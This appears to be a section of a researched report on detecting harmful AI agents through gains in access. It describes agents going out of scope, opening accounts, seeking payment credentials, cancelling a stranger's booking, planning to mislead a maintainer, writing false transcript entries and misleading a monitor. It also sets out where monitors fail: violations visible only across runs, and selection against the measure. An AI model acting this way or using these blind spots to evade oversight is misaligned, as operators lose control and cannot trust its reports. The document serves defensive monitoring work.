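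No agent broke out of its sandbox. Every run started with internet access, so that access did not distinguish the 10 runs in which agents went out of scope from the other 112, and its likelihood ratio was exactly 1. The choice of model mattered far more. Agents went out of scope in nine of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 (21%), one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with other models.

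Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the incidents of 2026 involved different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic's tests had an accidental internet connection, and AISI enabled its connection deliberately. An access alarm could have detected the OpenAI agents' gain, and a comparison of declared and actual access could have revealed the connection in Anthropic's tests. Neither check would have found anything when AISI's runs began, because the declared and actual access were the same.

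Some smaller gains in access did follow. One agent opened accounts on GitHub, where the project was hosted, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison, the agent also briefly had access to a sandbox where a suspicious member of the public was testing the code. A monitor could count a new outside account as an expansion, but it would probably be a weak sign because anyone on the internet can open one.

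The baseline was also unclear because AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and some prompts wrongly led them to believe that the task had no solution within its scope. But agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI now plans to require a justification for internet access in tests, and to limit that access more finely.

### Knowledge, influence, money and helpers

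Miller and Shapiro criticised earlier research for assuming that recorded permissions alone control access. An agent can become much more capable of harm without any change to the recorded permissions.

An agent may learn how to do harm without gaining any new access. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class. The assistant discovered that the booking system did not stop one customer from cancelling another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list. The man's account had the same rights before and after, but once the assistant knew it could cancel other people's reservations, it needed only one more step to do harm.

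Sensitive knowledge can also come from combining harmless facts. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes experiments in which one agent might have a table that matches customer numbers to names, and another a table that matches the same numbers to products. Neither table is sensitive, but someone who questions both agents can work out who bought what, even though each agent answers truthfully and within its permissions.

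An agent that lacks a permission can instead influence someone who has it. If the maintainer in the AISI case had given in, the agent's code would have become part of software that other people install, even though the agent never had the right to approve changes. The permission records would have shown an ordinary approval by the maintainer.

Money can buy access that a company's records do not cover. Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address while trying to open an account on the Python software registry. According to Anthropic, it tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. That failed, and it found a free email provider instead. Money acquired by an agent does not seem to have led to serious harm in any known case, so this gap is still mostly hypothetical.

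An agent can also act through others. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes an agent that cannot read sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to it. A review of the agent's own permissions would show nothing alarming. Such a review can also overstate what an agent can do. *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems* (2019) includes an example program in which one component has permission to use another but no way to change it.

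Attainable utility could in principle cover all of these gains, because it counts every route to a goal. But someone would have to estimate how likely a maintainer is to give in to pressure, or what an agent could do with $500. Those estimates would be much less reliable than a list of what each credential gives access to.

### Small gains across many agents

Suppose a company runs five agents and sets an alarm for each at 1.5 bits of excess, counting one bit for each system the agent can use but does not need. Each agent gains access to a different unneeded system: customer records, payroll, email, backups or the release system. Each has one bit of excess, so no alarm goes off. If the agents share credentials, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, every one of them can use all five systems. The group then has 5 bits of excess, more than three times the threshold.

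The company could add up the scores, but that would also add up the errors. Suppose the baseline wrongly assigns one bit to 5% of harmless agents, independently of each other. A single harmless agent never reaches 1.5 bits, but a group of five harmless agents does so 2.3% of the time. Among 1,000 agents, the errors would total about 50 bits and typically vary by about 7, so the five real bits would be too few to detect. This is a reason to keep the groups small and add up scores only for agents that share a system.

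Adding up gains measured separately also underestimates gains that work only in combination. In an example from *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), two agents contribute the numbers 12 and 34, which form the access code 1234. Suppose a lock allows three attempts. An agent that knows nothing about the code has a 0.03% chance of opening it, an agent that knows one half has a 3% chance, and an agent that knows both halves is certain to open it. The two separate gains add up to about 6 percentage points, but knowing both halves raises the chance by almost 100. Something similar happened on a larger scale in the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that agents on the shared message board, communicating through the minimal permissions they needed to install software, reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

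*AuthorityLens* (2026) proposes measuring groups by the average number of parties that must act together to bring about each possible outcome. If either of two agents can delete a database, the number for that outcome is one. If one agent has to request the deletion and the other has to approve it, the number is two. A fall in the average would give a warning that counting each agent's access separately does not. The measure probably overstates the protection a second agent adds when both run the same model, because whatever misleads one may mislead the other. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) raises the same concern about financial institutions whose agents share a model, where the whole fleet might exceed the institution's tolerance for risk even if each agent looks acceptable.

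Some violations can be detected only by comparing separate runs. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical scheduling assistant that is allowed to reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. Suppose the user is free on Tuesday and Thursday. The assistant offers Tuesday if Monday's appointment is an ordinary meeting and Thursday if it is a confidential interview. Either offer is harmless by itself, but the choice between them depends on the secret and could reveal it.

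Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor, however capable, cannot detect any violation of this kind if it examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm, because each run by itself complies with the policy. When nine language models judged the actions in such a pair of runs one by one, they almost always approved them, but they flagged the violation when they saw both runs together. None of the six safeguards that the researchers surveyed compares runs. Comparing runs would only partly solve the problem, because an agent that makes some choices at random will differ between runs anyway, which leaves the monitor with only statistical evidence.

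The problem is even harder across organisations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes detecting capability that builds up in a population of agents as an open problem, because no single operator can observe all the agents in an open environment.

### Training against the measure

A measure that predicts harm may stop predicting it once developers use it as a target. This argument, often called Goodhart's law, applies even if the agent intends nothing. Suppose a developer has ten candidate models, and each causes harm in one run in 1,000. In nine of them, the harm nearly always follows a recorded gain in access. In the tenth, it comes from access the agent had from the start. A developer who chooses the model with the fewest recorded gains will choose the tenth. It causes harm as often as the others, but an alarm based on gains in access would miss almost all of that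 harm instead of catching most of it.

Training can have the same effect as selection. Penalising an agent for measured gains encourages it to take less access, but equally encourages any other behaviour that keeps the measurement low. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes in Scientific American that AI systems have long found shortcuts that technically achieve a goal while violating their designers' intent.

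The penalty might still do some good. Turner and colleagues' agents caused fewer side effects when trained with one. But the developer could no longer use the same score to check whether the training had worked, and would need a separate measure that played no part in it. Keeping that measure separate takes discipline, because a developer who tries several fixes and keeps the one that stops the monitor's warnings is also selecting for behavior the monitor misses.

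One reply is that an agent has less influence over records kept outside it than over its own account of what it did. Anthropic's experience supports this, since one of its monitors flagged far more of the actions in one incident when it wasn't shown the agent's reasoning. Even a transcript of actions is not completely reliable if the agent can affect how it is written. METR found that agents had made small false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Logs from the server or network the agent uses are safer. Kanchi's experiments used logs in which each entry is mathematically linked to the one before, so later changes can be detected.

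But outside records solve only the problem of false accounts. The tenth model in the example would leave an accurate log that contained no gain in access.

### Other signs for the missed cases

An operator can cover many of these gaps with signs that do not depend on access growing.

| What an access alarm misses | Sign that could cover it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Harm with access the agent already has | Destructive commands | Little or no lead time |
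| Misuse of access granted broadly | Data leaving a system | Often comes late |
| Gains in knowledge, influence or money | Stated intent | Depends on what the agent writes |
| Small gains across many agents | Data leaving a system, added up for the group | Misses harm that stays inside |
| Violations visible only across runs | None of these three | Needs a comparison of runs |
| Models selected for few recorded gains | Destructive commands and data leaving a system | Fails if training targets these signs too |

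A check on destructive commands would have been the most direct protection in the Replit case. Such a check has to hold the command until someone approves it, because an alert after the deletion would be too late. It will also make mistakes, as the permission classifiers in coding agents do on ambiguous requests.

The AISI incident came to light on 28 July, when the institute's general security monitoring flagged an unusual transfer of data out of a system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so the warning came up to three days late. Monitoring for outgoing data would not have helped Lemkin, whose data was deleted in place.

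Stated intent can come earlier than either of these. In the AISI case, the agent's reasoning included plans to mislead the maintainer. In Anthropic's incident with an internal research model, the company's offline monitor did not flag the actions on their own, and it would probably have missed the break-in if the model had not noticed the harm and described it. With Mythos 5, the reasoning misled the same monitor, so an operator who ran the monitor both with and without the reasoning would probably have caught these last two incidents.
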